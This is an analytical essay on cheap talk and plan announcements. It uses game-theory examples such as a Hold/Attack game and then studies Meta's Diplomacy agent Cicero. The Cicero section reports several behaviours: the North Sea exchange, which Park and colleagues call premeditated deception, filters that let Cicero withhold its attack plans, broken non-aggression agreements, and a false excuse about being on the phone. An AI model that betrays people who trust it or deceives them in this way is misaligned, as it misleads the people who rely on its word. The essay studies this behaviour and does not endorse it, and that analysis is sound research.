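A suspicious listener will naturally want to ask a follow-up question. Baliga and Sjöström (2006), in *Durable Cheap Talk Equilibria*, found that where lying is possible, a listener who can't promise to stop asking may learn less. The table below uses their payoffs, with an invented story. A party approaches a walled town. It plans to trade at the north gate, to trade at the south gate or to raid, and the town thinks the three equally likely. The party's payoff comes first:

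| | Town opens north gate | Town opens south gate | Town keeps both shut | Town meets the party outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party plans to trade at the north gate | 4, 5 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Party plans to trade at the south gate | 0, 0 | 4, 5 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Party plans to raid | 3, −3 | 3, −3 | 1, 3 | −1, −1 |

Suppose the party can send only one message. Traders say "We have come to trade" without naming a gate, and the town meets them outside. Raiders don't send the same message, because they would get −1 from a meeting outside and get 1 from shut gates. The message is partially informative, and the town's average payoff is about 3.67.

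Now suppose the town can ask a second question. Once it believes that the party has come to trade, it wants to know which gate to open. Traders are happy to answer, since the right gate gives them 4 instead of 2. But raiders can foresee this question, and they get 3 if they also claim to be traders and then name a gate. The first message therefore no longer excludes raiders, and the town does best to ignore all talk and keep both gates shut. Its payoff falls to 3 and the traders' to 1. The town would be better off if it could commit to asking only once.

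Baliga and Sjöström call an equilibrium *durable* if the listener's freedom to ask again doesn't undermine it. In their other main example, the same freedom helps the listener. With one message, three of the four kinds of speaker can credibly send the same vague message, and the listener's average payoff is 2. Further questions would break up that group, so the vague message is no longer credible. An equilibrium in which all four kinds identify themselves survives, and the listener gets 5. Both results assume that the listener still believes the first answer while asking for more.

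If the town knew that the party couldn't make false statements, it would have no reason to limit its questions. Raiders couldn't claim to be traders, so traders could safely name their gate. Similarly, a partner who met with silence in Dye's version could ask, "Do you have a settled plan?" A negotiator with a plan couldn't truthfully say no, and refusing to answer would reveal that there was one.

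### What the rule buys when plans can change

All of this assumes that the plan stays the same after the speaker reports it, though some changes do little harm. If the negotiator sometimes drops a plan for reasons unrelated to the partner, the partner should discount the negotiator's reports, as Roberto did with Susan's. But a smaller planned attack still brings fewer guards, so the negotiator still has a reason to disclose it.

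Frequent changes of plan make selective silence more useful, because the negotiator can choose when to speak. If it picks a new plan at random on each of three days, there is a 58% chance that on at least one day its plan will be to send no units. It can truthfully announce the plan that day and say nothing on the others. But there is only a 25% chance that its plan on the last day will be to send none.

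The partner can protect itself by asking again just before it has to commit its troops. If the negotiator won't repeat an earlier announcement, the partner should treat the refusal as silence about the current plan and guard against the worst. A listener that does this gets much of the benefit of the correction standard, even if the speaker has no separate duty to correct, as long as the speaker can answer in time.

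However, even a report made at the last possible moment comes before the partner's response. A negotiator that would attack only an unguarded border can still truthfully report a plan to send no units, so the partner would be wise to keep a guard there.

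## How a sincere announcement becomes misleading

A speaker that can replan after its last report can mislead a listener time after time without sending one insincere message. The argument runs as follows:

1. The speaker sends a message that matches its current plan.
2. The listener believes the message and chooses her action to suit.
3. The speaker computes its best action afresh, given what the listener will now do, and gets a different answer.
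4. The listener doesn't hear of the new plan in time to react.
5. The listener has therefore acted on a plan that the speaker no longer has, although its message was sincere.

A sincere announcement can become misleading without any wish to deceive. The speaker only has to take the listener's response into account when it replans, as any competent planner would. If the same circumstances recur with another trusting listener, that listener will be misled too.

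Step 3 depends on the payoffs. When Susan told Roberto that she was going to Eatery 2, his belief gave her another reason to go there, so replanning would not have changed her plan.

### The Hold/Attack game

In the following game, an invented example, replanning does reverse the plan. It resembles the border scene, except that the two sides act at the same moment, so the speaker has to predict the listener's move instead of watching it. The speaker's payoff comes first:

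| | Listener guards | Listener opens |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker holds | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Speaker attacks | 0, 1 | 6, 0 |

Suppose the speaker expects the listener to guard. Holding would give it 2 and attacking 0, so it plans to hold and says, "I plan to hold." If the listener believes this, she does best to open, which gives her 4 instead of 2. But once the speaker expects her to open, attacking gives it 6 and holding only 4, so it attacks and she gets 0.

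This game has no pure equilibrium, meaning a pair of definite actions from which neither side would want to switch. If the speaker holds and the listener guards, the listener would rather open. If she opens, the speaker would rather attack. If it attacks, she would rather guard, and if she guards, it would rather hold.

It does have a mixed equilibrium, in which each side randomizes so that the other is indifferent between its two actions. If the speaker attacks with probability $p$, the listener is indifferent when guarding and opening are worth the same to her:

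$$2(1-p)+p=4(1-p), \quad\text{so } p=\tfrac23.$$

If the listener guards with probability $g$, the speaker is indifferent when holding and attacking are worth the same:

$$2g+4(1-g)=6(1-g), \quad\text{so } g=\tfrac12.$$

The speaker then gets 3 on average and the listener gets 4/3. If the speaker could commit to holding, the listener would open and both would get 4.

Talk alone can't get them there, because whatever the speaker says, the two sides still have to play the game in the table afterwards, and it has only one equilibrium. Schlag and Vida prove more generally that, under their theory of credible talk, when talk comes before action, the outcome is always an equilibrium of the underlying game or a random mixture of equilibria that the speaker likes equally well.

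One of their examples is matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. Each player has to be unpredictable, so the only credible message is that the speaker might take either action, which gives the listener no information. The speaker in the Hold/Attack game is in the same position.

A trusted mediator wouldn't help either. Suppose the mediator drew a pair of actions at random and privately told each side which action to take. The scheme is a correlated equilibrium if both sides do best to obey. According to Calvó-Armengol, in *The Set of Correlated Equilibria 2 x 2 Games*, competitive games where each side has two actions have only one correlated equilibrium. The Hold/Attack game is one of these games, and its correlated equilibrium is the same as its mixed equilibrium.

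### Changes that the listener didn't cause

Plans also change for reasons unrelated to the listener. To isolate these, suppose attacking an open border is worth only 3 to the speaker, so the speaker would hold no matter what the listener did. But with probability $r$, something happens after the speaker's announcement, such as a change of government, that makes it attack no matter what the listener does.

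Opening now gives the listener $4(1-r)$ on average, and guarding gives her $2(1-r)+r$, or $2-r$. She should open as long as $r$ is below 2/3. Even if the speaker reverses half its plans, opening gives her 2 and guarding 1.5. She can tolerate so many reversals because guarding needlessly lowers her payoff by 2, whereas leaving the border open to an attack lowers it by only 1.

In the original game, no single value of $r$ describes the speaker, because it holds if it expects the listener to guard and attacks if it expects her to open. A listener who had always guarded might have seen the speaker keep hundreds of sincere announcements and still lose her land the first time she opened.

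A speaker that abandons its announced plans because of outside news should do so about equally often whether listeners guard or open, while one that is reacting to the listener should do so mostly with listeners who trusted it. We can't tell these cases apart from an overall rate of broken announcements. In one of the games run by Shi and colleagues, for example, GPT-5.2 often dropped a plan it had announced truthfully. It had read the other players' announcements in between, which may have prompted the change, but the overall rate isn't enough to confirm that.

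### What sincerity replaces

The two credibility tests address different risks. A listener needs an announcement to be self-signalling because a speaker with a different plan might otherwise make the same announcement. If she knows that training has made the speaker reliably sincere, she can rule this out without looking at the speaker's payoffs, so sincerity training can substitute for self-signalling.

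An announcement can be sincere without being self-committing, because self-commitment depends on what the speaker will want to do once the listener believes the announcement. In the Hold/Attack game, a sincere "I plan to hold" rules out a speaker that was already planning to attack, but not one that will start planning to attack when the listener opens.

The difference becomes clear if the speaker has to seal its orders before it speaks and can't recall them. The table gives the equilibrium payoffs with and without sealed orders, assuming that the listener knows which rules apply:

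| | Speaker can replan after speaking | Speaker has sealed its orders |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker can lie | 3, 4/3 | 3, 4/3 |
| Speaker is always sincere | 3, 4/3 | 4, 4 |

Sealed orders don't help if the speaker can lie, because it wants the border left open and will say "hold" whatever its orders are. A sincere speaker with sealed orders can say "hold" only if it is true. If it has ordered an attack, it must admit this or say nothing, and the listener will guard the border in both cases. The speaker therefore does better to order its troops to hold and say so. Sincerity helps a great deal here, but only once the action can no longer change.

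In the stag hunt, sincerity helps even without sealed orders. Both "stag" and "rabbits" are self-committing, so Calliope can rely on either announcement if she knows that Artemis is sincere. Aumann worried that a hunter planning to hunt rabbits would say "stag", and sincerity training removes that lie.

However, a sincere hunter reports the plan she has, which may be the worse one. Suppose Artemis thinks Calliope is as likely to hunt rabbits as stag. Hunting rabbits is then worth 7.5 to Artemis on average and hunting stag 4.5, so she plans to hunt rabbits and says so. Calliope hunts rabbits too, and each gets 7. If Artemis had insincerely said "stag" and expected Calliope to believe her, she would then have switched to stag herself, and each would have got 9.

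Charness's experiment suggests that this matters in practice. Students without messages mostly chose rabbits, yet speakers who announced "stag" before choosing nearly always hunted stag. If speakers' plans before writing resembled the choices of the silent groups, strict sincerity would have required most of them to announce rabbits. They may have announced "stag" more as a proposal than as a report of their plans.

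A sincere agent could also make a proposal by saying "Let's both hunt stag" or "I'll hunt stag if you will." Neither sentence misstates its current plan. Training that covered only flat statements of intent would still let the agent say both, but training that discouraged any mention of an action it wasn't already planning could stop it from saying either.

Agranov reviews laboratory experiments in *Communication in Games* and reports that an announcement by one player is highly effective in stag hunts where both players benefit equally from the better outcome. It is much less effective when only one of them benefits.

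In the prisoner's dilemma, being sincere changes what Susan announces but not the result. She does better with low effort whatever Roberto does, so her sincere announcement is "I will put in low effort." Roberto believes her and also puts in low effort. Each gets 6, the same as if they hadn't talked. Schlag and Vida point out that if Susan talked about work she had already done, she could be completely open with Roberto, because nothing she said would affect his choice.

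An honest warning can do harm when the listeners are human. In Duffy and Feltovich's prisoner's dilemma, listeners cooperated far less often after a warning of defection than after a promise to cooperate. A rule that replaced false promises with true warnings would have protected some listeners from exploitation but probably also reduced cooperation.

Agranov finds that talk generally increases cooperation in social dilemmas, where each person gains by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate. Face-to-face conversation works best and free written chat also helps, but talk has little or no effect when players can only announce their intended actions. Agranov attributes the gains partly to informal agreements and partly to the attention that talk draws to social norms, but a bare report of the speaker's current plan provides neither.

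### Can the listener discount the announcement?

A rational listener who knows the payoffs will not simply believe "I plan to hold". In the mixed equilibrium, her expectations are right on average, so her scepticism protects her from being systematically fooled. But she gets 4/3 and the speaker gets 3, when both could have had 4 with trust.

A rational listener who doesn't know the speaker's payoffs can still be misled often. Suppose 60% of speakers are steady, because attacking an open border is worth only 3 to them. The other 40% are opportunists, with the payoffs in the original table. The listener habitually guards against anyone who says nothing, so before speaking, both kinds plan to hold, and both sincerely say so.

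Opening then gives her 2.4 on average, and guarding gives her 1.6. She should therefore open, even though she is attacked after a sincere announcement in 40% of her encounters. Knowing that every speaker is sincere doesn't help her tell the two kinds apart, since both have the same plan when they speak. She should keep opening until opportunists make up two thirds of speakers. If outside news also leads a fifth of the steady speakers to attack, that threshold falls to 7/12, or about 58%.

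Experiments on trust games give some idea of how people discount announcements in practice. The first player decides whether to rely on the second, who can then gain by letting the first down. Standard theory predicts that the first player will refuse, whatever the second says.

Agranov describes a version by Charness and Dufwenberg in which chance can hide whether the second player let the first one down. First players became somewhat more willing to trust second players who could write whatever they liked, but not those whose only available message was the ready-made sentence "I promise to choose Roll", where Roll is the cooperative action. People may therefore give less weight to a standard announcement than to one written for the occasion. They might be just as sceptical of a trained agent's routine plan reports, even if the agent always meant them.

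### Corrections and the last word

The speaker could instead tell the listener about each change of plan. In the Hold/Attack game, a speaker that replans after every reply and always reports the result will go round in circles:

| Speaker expects the listener to | Speaker's sincere message | Listener's response |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | "I plan to hold." | Decides to open |
| Open | "I now plan to attack." | Decides to guard |
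| Guard | "I plan to hold after all." | Decides to open |

The speaker reports every change of plan, but each message stays accurate at most until the listener next replies. The outcome for each side depends on when the conversation ends.

Suppose the listener can't change her final decision, but the speaker can see it and revise the plan once more without telling her. If the last message was "hold", she has opened the border and the speaker attacks, so the speaker gets 6 and she gets 0. If it was "attack", she has guarded the border and the speaker holds, so each gets 2. If the conversation is equally likely to end on either message, the speaker averages 4 and the listener 1. She would have got 2 by ignoring the conversation and keeping the border guarded.

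A listener who looks ahead will take account of who can still change course at the end. The same payoffs then lead to three different outcomes:

| At the end of the talk | Result | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker can't change its plan, and the listener knows the plan when she acts | Hold and open | 4, 4 |
| Neither side knows the other's final choice when it acts | Both randomize | 3, 4/3 |
| Listener can't change her choice, and the speaker sees it before acting | Guard and hold | 2, 2 |

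The speaker does worst when it is free to react last, because the listener foresees the attack and stays on guard. It does best when it gives up that freedom and the listener knows it has. A duty to correct has the same effect if the speaker must always report a change while the listener can still respond. Any attack would then meet a guarded border and give the speaker 0. A speaker that saw this would say "hold" and not revise it, while one that looks only one step ahead would keep issuing corrections endlessly.

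*Preopening and equilibrium selection* (Calcagno and Lovo, 2010) studies a game in which players publicly post the actions they are thinking of taking, and each player must play whatever they have posted at the end. The posting system sometimes fails, so a player who posts something misleading may be unable to replace it in time. When the failures affect players separately, the model predicts a single outcome, the most "sensible" pure equilibrium of the game. A deadline can therefore discourage misleading announcements when players risk being unable to revise them. But the result is about reaching a pure equilibrium, which the Hold/Attack game doesn't have.

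People whose interests agree can also keep correcting their plans without reaching agreement. Suppose Susan announces Eatery 1 at the same moment as Roberto announces Eatery 2. Each then switches to the other's choice, so they are still planning to go to different places. Farrell and Rabin call this a "sidewalk shuffle", after two pedestrians who keep stepping aside in the same direction. With enough time to talk, Susan and Roberto will settle on one restaurant, since once they both name the same one, neither wants to change.

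Coordinating is harder when each player prefers a different meeting place, as in the battle of the sexes. In an experiment by Cooper and colleagues, which Agranov reviews, pairs playing such a game coordinated 48% of the time without communicating, 55% when both players announced their intentions, and 95% when only one did. Two sincere announcements can conflict, which leaves the players without the clear plan that a single announcement gives the listener.

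### Longer conversations about plans

Aumann and Hart studied long conversations in which one side had private information. In the Hold/Attack game, both sides know all the payoffs, and the only uncertainty is about what each will do. Models of long talk about plans give a different kind of guarantee.

Rabin (1994), in *A Model of Pre-Game Communication*, rejected the strong forms of two common beliefs about conversation between two players who know the whole game: that it leads them to an equilibrium, and that it leads them to an efficient one. His main result assumes equilibrium and guarantees each player a minimum payoff when the conversation is long. This minimum is the player's lowest payoff among the equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without hurting the other.

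In the battle of the sexes, a player gets 2 for getting their own way and 1 for going along with the other's choice, so the minimum is 1. Farrell and Rabin explain that the worst a player can do is give up and say, "You choose." In the stag hunt, the minimum is 9 for each hunter, because hunting stag together is better for both than any other equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the minimum is 6. In the Hold/Attack game, the only equilibrium on the list is the mixed one, so the minimum is 3 for the speaker and 4/3 for the listener, which they could have had without talking.

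*A suggested interpretation of some experimental results* (2002) adapted Rabin's model to conversations of limited length. Data from battle-of-the-sexes and bargaining experiments were generally consistent with both the original and adapted models. These results support the model in games where players disagree about which equilibrium to choose, but they don't test it in a game where no announced action can last.

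Jamison (2012), in *Valuable Cheap Talk and Equilibrium Selection*, removes the limit on conversation. In every round, the players simultaneously announce the actions they expect to take. They begin with a shared forecast of how people usually play the game. Each player also has a record, the average of their credible announcements so far. After the first round, an announcement counts as credible only if it is very nearly a best response to the forecast or to the other player's record. Credible announcements slowly shift the forecast, and players can reset their own records.

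If the records settle down, the players believe them and act on them. Jamison proves that the conversation can then settle only on an equilibrium, and that it can settle on any of them. He then adds the assumption that players avoid ways of talking that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. In two-player games where all the payoffs differ, this rules out every equilibrium that is worse for both players than some other equilibrium.

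Jamison concludes that Aumann's argument fails in the stag hunt if talk is unlimited. Players know they will eventually agree on an equilibrium, so nobody can hope to trick the other into hunting stag alone. A player who keeps announcing "stag" must be hoping that both will hunt it. Jamison assumes that players believe a settled conversation, which Aumann would not grant. But the assumption is at least safe in the stag hunt, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag has no reason to do anything else.

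The same rules show how a sincere plan loses its credibility in the Hold/Attack game. "Hold" is a best response only if the listener guards at least half the time. At first, the forecast may be that she will almost always guard, so "hold" counts as credible and she replies "open". As her replies accumulate, both the forecast and her record come to show her opening more than half the time. "Hold" then stops being credible, and "attack" becomes credible instead. If the conversation settles, it must settle on the mixed equilibrium, in which the speaker attacks two thirds of the time. Jamison notes that some conversations may never settle.

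*The power and limits of sequential communication in coordination games* (2019) assumes instead that players ignore what they have said to each other unless they reach an agreement. Such a listener wouldn't act on "I plan to hold" without an agreement, even if the speaker were sincere. That might protect her, but only until the speaker proposed that it hold while she opened. Both would like that agreement, but the speaker would then gain by breaking it.

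### A speaker that foresees its own change of plan

A more capable planner could predict that it will attack if the listener believes its announcement. Developers could then train it to meet a stricter standard: announce a plan only if it would still have that plan after being believed. Every announcement that met this standard would be self-committing.

The stricter standard removes the difficulty in the stag hunt. Artemis can sincerely say "stag" even if she was leaning towards rabbits, because she will hunt stag once Calliope believes her. In the prisoner's dilemma, "low effort" is still the only announcement Susan can sincerely make.

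In the Hold/Attack game, as at the border, neither definite plan meets the standard. Only the forecast "I will attack with probability 2/3" could stay accurate once the listener believed it. She would then be indifferent between guarding and opening, and if she guarded half the time, the speaker would have no reason to depart from its forecast, but no positive reason to follow it either. A speaker with foresight can avoid misleading her by making this forecast, but the two still get only 3 and 4/3.

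The stricter standard also depends on how well the speaker predicts the listener. The speaker does better to hold whenever it thinks the listener is more likely to guard her border than to open it. So if the speaker expects most listeners to disbelieve "I plan to hold", it can make the announcement and, as far as it can tell, satisfy even the stricter standard. But if this listener believes the announcement and opens her border, and the speaker finds out before it acts, it will do better to attack.

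## Cicero: a system trained to speak from its current plan

The speaker in the Hold/Attack game reports its current plan, hears a reply and plans again. Meta's Cicero worked in much the same way, and its designers tested it in games of Diplomacy with people. Cicero is small and old compared with later language models, but its designers described in unusual detail how its plans became messages and how often the messages didn't match the plans.

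### The game

Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) set out the rules of Diplomacy in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. Seven players each run a European power and fight over a map of 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. A player who holds 18 supply centres wins outright. On a normal turn, players negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at once. A unit can stay put, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including another player's. If two units contest a region, the one with more support usually gets it, and if support is equal, neither moves, so a player without allies makes little progress.

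Agreements are not binding. A player can promise support, hear the reply and then order something else, and nobody finds out until all the orders are in. This is cheap talk about plans, with the same timing as in the Hold/Attack game.

Cicero entered 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. The games stopped at a fixed date, and players shared the points according to how many supply centres they held. Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. Nobody had told the players that an AI was in their game. They also couldn't see one another's usernames, so a reputation could build up within a game but not carry over to the next.

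DeepMind's Diplomacy agents, described in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, negotiated through a formal protocol, but Cicero wrote ordinary English.

### Teaching a model to write what it plans

Cicero's two main parts were a planner, which chose moves, and a dialogue model, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model that wrote the messages. To make the messages fit the moves, the researchers gave the dialogue model an *intent* for every message, a list of orders for Cicero and the player it was addressing. Bakhtin and colleagues define a message's intent as the orders its sender and recipient would most likely give, in this turn and several later ones, if there were no further dialogue after the recipient got the message.

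The dialogue model learned from almost 13 million messages in 40,408 games that people had played online. The records included players' messages and final orders, but not what they were planning as they wrote. The final orders would have been a poor substitute, because a player might have been lying or might have changed plans later in the turn.

The researchers trained a separate model to predict players' orders from their conversations. To deal with lies, they scored each turn by how likely a player was to open the next one with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores from the training data. To deal with changes of plan, they showed the model each conversation only up to the message it was labelling, and added an invented message from each player saying, "I've entered those orders." The model then predicted orders as though the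 pair had just reached an agreement.

The researchers compared the resulting labels with a small set of messages they had marked by hand. The label contained the orders mentioned in the message 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method. These figures measure how well the labels matched the words, not how honest the players were.

The method could use even lies as training data. If someone wrote "I'll support you into Belgium" while planning an attack, the method would most likely label the message with an order to support, since an honest writer of those words would have given that order. The dialogue model then learned to use the sentence when the plan was to support. People about to attack a neighbour rarely tell them, however, so the dialogue model had few examples of how to talk honestly to someone Cicero was going to attack.

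Two expert players from the research team judged messages written for 126 game situations. They found 92.9% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan, before any filtering. A version given the board but not the plan still scored 83.3%, presumably because many messages would fit almost any plan. Giving the model the plan cut the number of inconsistent messages from 21 to 9. The experts had picked interesting situations, so the rate in ordinary play may differ.

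### Replanning after every message

During a game, the planner supplied the intent. The process ran as follows:

1. The planner predicts every player's orders from the board and the conversations so far, and chooses the orders that serve Cicero best.
2. From the orders the other player might plausibly give, it picks the ones that would help Cicero most.
3. The dialogue model writes candidate messages to fit both sets of orders.
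4. Filters discard the unsuitable candidates, and Cicero sends one of the rest.
5. Whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, the planner starts again from step 1.
6. When the turn ends, Cicero plays the orders it computed last.

Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which replanning looks reasonable. Cicero, playing France, asks England whether they should call off their fight. If England agrees, Cicero withdraws its fleet. If England says it can't trust Cicero, Cicero attacks. If England agrees but also asks Cicero to pull its armies back from the coast, Cicero withdraws the fleet and keeps the armies where they are. Each reply changes the planner's forecast of what England will do.

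But step 5 can also drop a promised move once the promise has made another move more profitable, as in the Hold/Attack game. Only one term in the planner's final calculation worked against this. The planner chose the orders $a$ that maximised

$$u(a)+\lambda\log\tau(a),\qquad \lambda=0.003.$$

Here $u(a)$ is Cicero's expected score from the orders $a$, given the predictions for everyone else, and $\tau(a)$ is the estimated probability that a human player would give those orders after the same conversations. If people who promise support usually provide it, the second term favours keeping the promise.

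With a weight of 0.003, this preference is weak. Suppose that after a certain conversation 90% of human players would give the promised support and 1% would attack. The second term favours support by $0.003\times\ln 90$, or about 0.0135. If the planner scored moves on the scale that the researchers used elsewhere, where an outright win is worth 1 and an average player gets 0.143, an attack would outweigh this preference if it raised Cicero's expected score by just 0.014.

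A low weight made sense because an agent guided only by past dialogue is easy to exploit, as Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), explains. A player could tell such an agent they were glad it had agreed to leave Paris, and it might leave, because in the training data such messages appeared only after a real agreement. However, the researchers used a larger weight when predicting other players' moves, so the planner treated those players' words as a stronger guide to their moves than Cicero's words were to its own.

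An intent is defined as what the players would do after the recipient has the message. In play, though, the planner computed Cicero's orders before the dialogue model wrote anything. Cicero's messages could therefore be sincere as reports of what it would do if the talking stopped just before it spoke, which is the same sense in which the negotiator at the border was sincere.

### Promises about later turns

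Cicero's planner worked only on the current turn. A message such as "I'll help you take Belgium next time" also requires a plan for the next turn, so the researchers used a model that imitated people. Given Cicero's current orders, the model filled in the orders a human player would most likely have in mind for the following turn. Brown and colleagues explain that they skipped careful planning for that turn to save time, because the future position was too uncertain for such planning to matter as much.

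A promise about a later turn could therefore match Cicero's intent perfectly and still not predict what the planner would choose on that turn, because the planner had never evaluated that choice. The intent also extended no further than the next round of moves, so it could not represent a lasting alliance or a promise never to enter a region.

The models that processed Cicero's dialogue also typically received only a few turns of it, according to one of the researchers who answered questions on Reddit in December 2022 under the name MetaAI_Official. An older promise could therefore be missing from the models' input, in which case the small weight on past dialogue could not favour keeping it.

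Cicero's messages about the next set of orders were thus sincere about its current plan. Diplomacy players also need to know whom they can trust for the next few years of the game, but Cicero's messages about this were closer to an imitation of what players usually say.

### What Cicero left unsaid

The dialogue model sometimes wrote messages that contradicted the intent it had received. In one example from Meta, Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move to Venice and then contradicted the request. To catch messages that contradicted the plan, a filter estimated how likely Cicero's planned orders were before and after each candidate message, and blocked any that made those orders clearly less likely.

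Brown and colleagues tested this filter on 1,013 messages, including 20 contradictions. It caught 13 of the 20 (65%), but also blocked 24% of the sound messages. With so few contradictions, the true share it catches could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. The researchers also chose the filter's threshold using these same messages, which may have inflated the result.

The researchers added another filter to stop Cicero from sending messages that would undermine its own plan, such as telling a player which of their territories it was about to attack. For each of eight candidate messages, the filter predicted how the recipient would respond and estimated what Cicero's planned orders would then be worth. If these values differed enough, which the researchers expected about 15% of the time, the filter dropped the three lowest-valued messages, and one of the other five was chosen at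 random.

Cicero was selectively silent by design. According to its developers (MetaAI_Official), it always gave the dialogue model the action it intended, but it might "strategically withhold details of its plans" from a player it had chosen to attack.

The value filter kept Cicero's planned orders fixed while predicting the response, so it didn't select messages for making a better betrayal possible. But it was still more likely to remove a false message that hurt Cicero than one that helped it. Suppose Cicero plans to attack a neighbour, and one of the eight candidate messages wrongly promises peace. If the check for contradictions misses it, the value filter will probably rate it highly, because a reassured neighbour is easier to attack. The researchers tested each filter separately, so their figures can't show how often this happened.

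Cicero also had no mechanism for correcting earlier messages when its plan changed. A separate model decided when to write and to whom, based on the board and the conversation but not the intents, so a change of plan didn't itself trigger a message. The researchers added a rule that Cicero should try to write to a player whenever its first plan for the turn had the two of them helping each other or attacking the same opponent. They list no such rule for a plan to attack that player.

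A suspicious player could have asked Cicero about its plans. In Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie*, Andrew Goff, an expert player who worked on Cicero, said that it learned not to volunteer information but would usually answer a specific question honestly. He also said that Cicero performed better when it told the truth, even if that meant announcing an attack to the victim. If he is right, using the value filter to hide plans helped Cicero little. Experts preferred the messages the filter kept to those it discarded, but only 62% of the time. Even an honest answer described a plan that Cicero would recompute as soon as it sent the message.

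### The North Sea dispute

When Meta announced Cicero, its developer Mike Lewis wrote that it was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind...", according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*. Bakhtin and colleagues called it "largely honest and helpful". The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* went further and said that Cicero "always plays straight".

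*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) draws the opposite conclusion from the game transcripts. Its main example is a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that it was ready and that England thought it had French support.

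Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that a change of mind can't explain it, because Cicero allied itself with England only after planning with Germany to betray England.

The developers had given their side eight months earlier, in the Reddit session. MetaAI_Official said that Cicero didn't always follow through because it "may change its mind", but that it didn't intentionally lie. Goff added that you could see it meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later. Both remarks are about Cicero in general, so they defend the design but don't explain the North Sea exchange.

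Park and colleagues are right about this exchange only if Cicero's intent already ruled out helping England when it made the promise. They infer this from the order of the messages, which would be strong evidence if Cicero were human, since people's plans usually last longer than a few minutes. But Cicero's planner treated the agreement with Germany as just another part of the conversation to take into account, so it could have dropped the invasion before the message to England and resumed it afterwards.

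If the developers are right, Cicero must have planned to invade, then planned to help England, then gone back to the invasion, with each message accurate when it was sent. Cicero's design allows this, and England's trust would make an invasion look better. But this explanation requires two changes of plan, while a false promise requires none. Bakhtin and colleagues also admit that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans, so a false promise is quite possible.

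Cicero may also have had no plan that either matched or conflicted with the promise. The promise was that France would help *if* somebody invaded, but an intent was a list of orders and could not express a condition. And if the promise was about a later turn, the orders behind it came from the model that imitated people.

The word "premeditated" adds the claim that Cicero made the promise in order to leave England exposed. Nothing in the published design plans a series of messages towards such an end. The value filter comes closest, but it compared candidates for only one message at a time. Park and colleagues' broader charge of deception doesn't require premeditation. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not the system has beliefs and goals of its own. A speaker that was sincere every time, but regularly changed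 its plan to act against whoever believed it, could meet that definition.

Park and colleagues and Cicero's developers disagree partly about what honesty requires. Park and colleagues say that an honest commitment must be sincere when made and then kept. The developers claim only that Cicero was sincere, and concede that it didn't always keep its word. Even on the developers' account, Cicero should have told England that its plan had changed, but the messages that Park and colleagues describe include no such warning.

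Their other examples fit the developers' account more easily. Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, and soon after suggested to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero said it had expected Russia to attack first. That answer is poor evidence of why the planner attacked, because Brown and colleagues report that the dialogue model was commonly weak at explaining the reasons for a set of moves.

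After one ten-minute outage, Cicero falsely told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Its intents covered only moves in the game, so training it to speak from its plans did nothing to prevent this.

### What intent logs could settle

A record of the intent behind each message would resolve much of the North Sea dispute. The most important entry is the one from when Cicero made its promise to England.

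| Intent when Cicero promised to help England | Intent at the end of the turn | What the log would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that help England | Orders that help the invasion | A sincere promise that Cicero later dropped |
| Orders that help the invasion | Orders that help the invasion | A false promise that the filters missed |
| Orders with no bearing on the North Sea | Any | A promise with no plan behind it |

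The log wouldn't show why a plan had changed. To find out, someone could rerun Cicero from the same position with different replies from England, as Bakhtin and colleagues did in their example where France offers to call off a fight. If the invasion returned to the plan only when England sounded reassured, the promise itself would have created the incentive to invade.

Such a rerun is possible in principle. According to *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*, the guide to the released code, Meta published the trained models and the records of Cicero's games. But the records include only conversations with players who agreed to publication. If a missing conversation had influenced the planner, a rerun could produce a different plan for that reason alone.

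### Counting broken promises

We can't tell from individual exchanges how often Cicero broke its word. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 new games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. Turns lasted ten minutes, and the players knew in advance that they would face an AI. They marked the messages they sent as truthful, neutral or lies, and those they received as truths or lies. Cicero won 20 of the games.

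To count broken commitments, the researchers used a program that translates English sentences into structured descriptions of moves. A commitment counted as broken if a player announced a move, or agreed to make it, and then didn't order it. The count doesn't distinguish lies from changes of plan or honest mistakes.

| Messages | Number sent | Broken commitments | Recipient thought it was a lie |
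|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to humans | 6,960 | 53 (0.76%) | 14.4% |
| Humans to humans | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 7.1% |
| Humans to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | – |

Cicero broke fewer commitments per message than people did, but it also sent about twice as many messages, about 205 per game compared with 107 for a human player. If we include the messages that copies of Cicero sent each other, Cicero broke about 1.3 commitments per game and a human player about 1.4. So Cicero's lower rate per message comes largely from sending more messages in which it broke no commitment.

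The detector was also unreliable. Only about half of the cases it flagged were genuine (precision 0.51), and it missed 29% of the genuine ones (recall 0.71). If its error rates were the same for everyone, the true figures would be about 0.55% for Cicero and 0.9% to 1.1% for humans, and the comparison would still hold. But that assumption is generous, because the detector looked back only one message and so would do worst with players who settled their plans over long exchanges.

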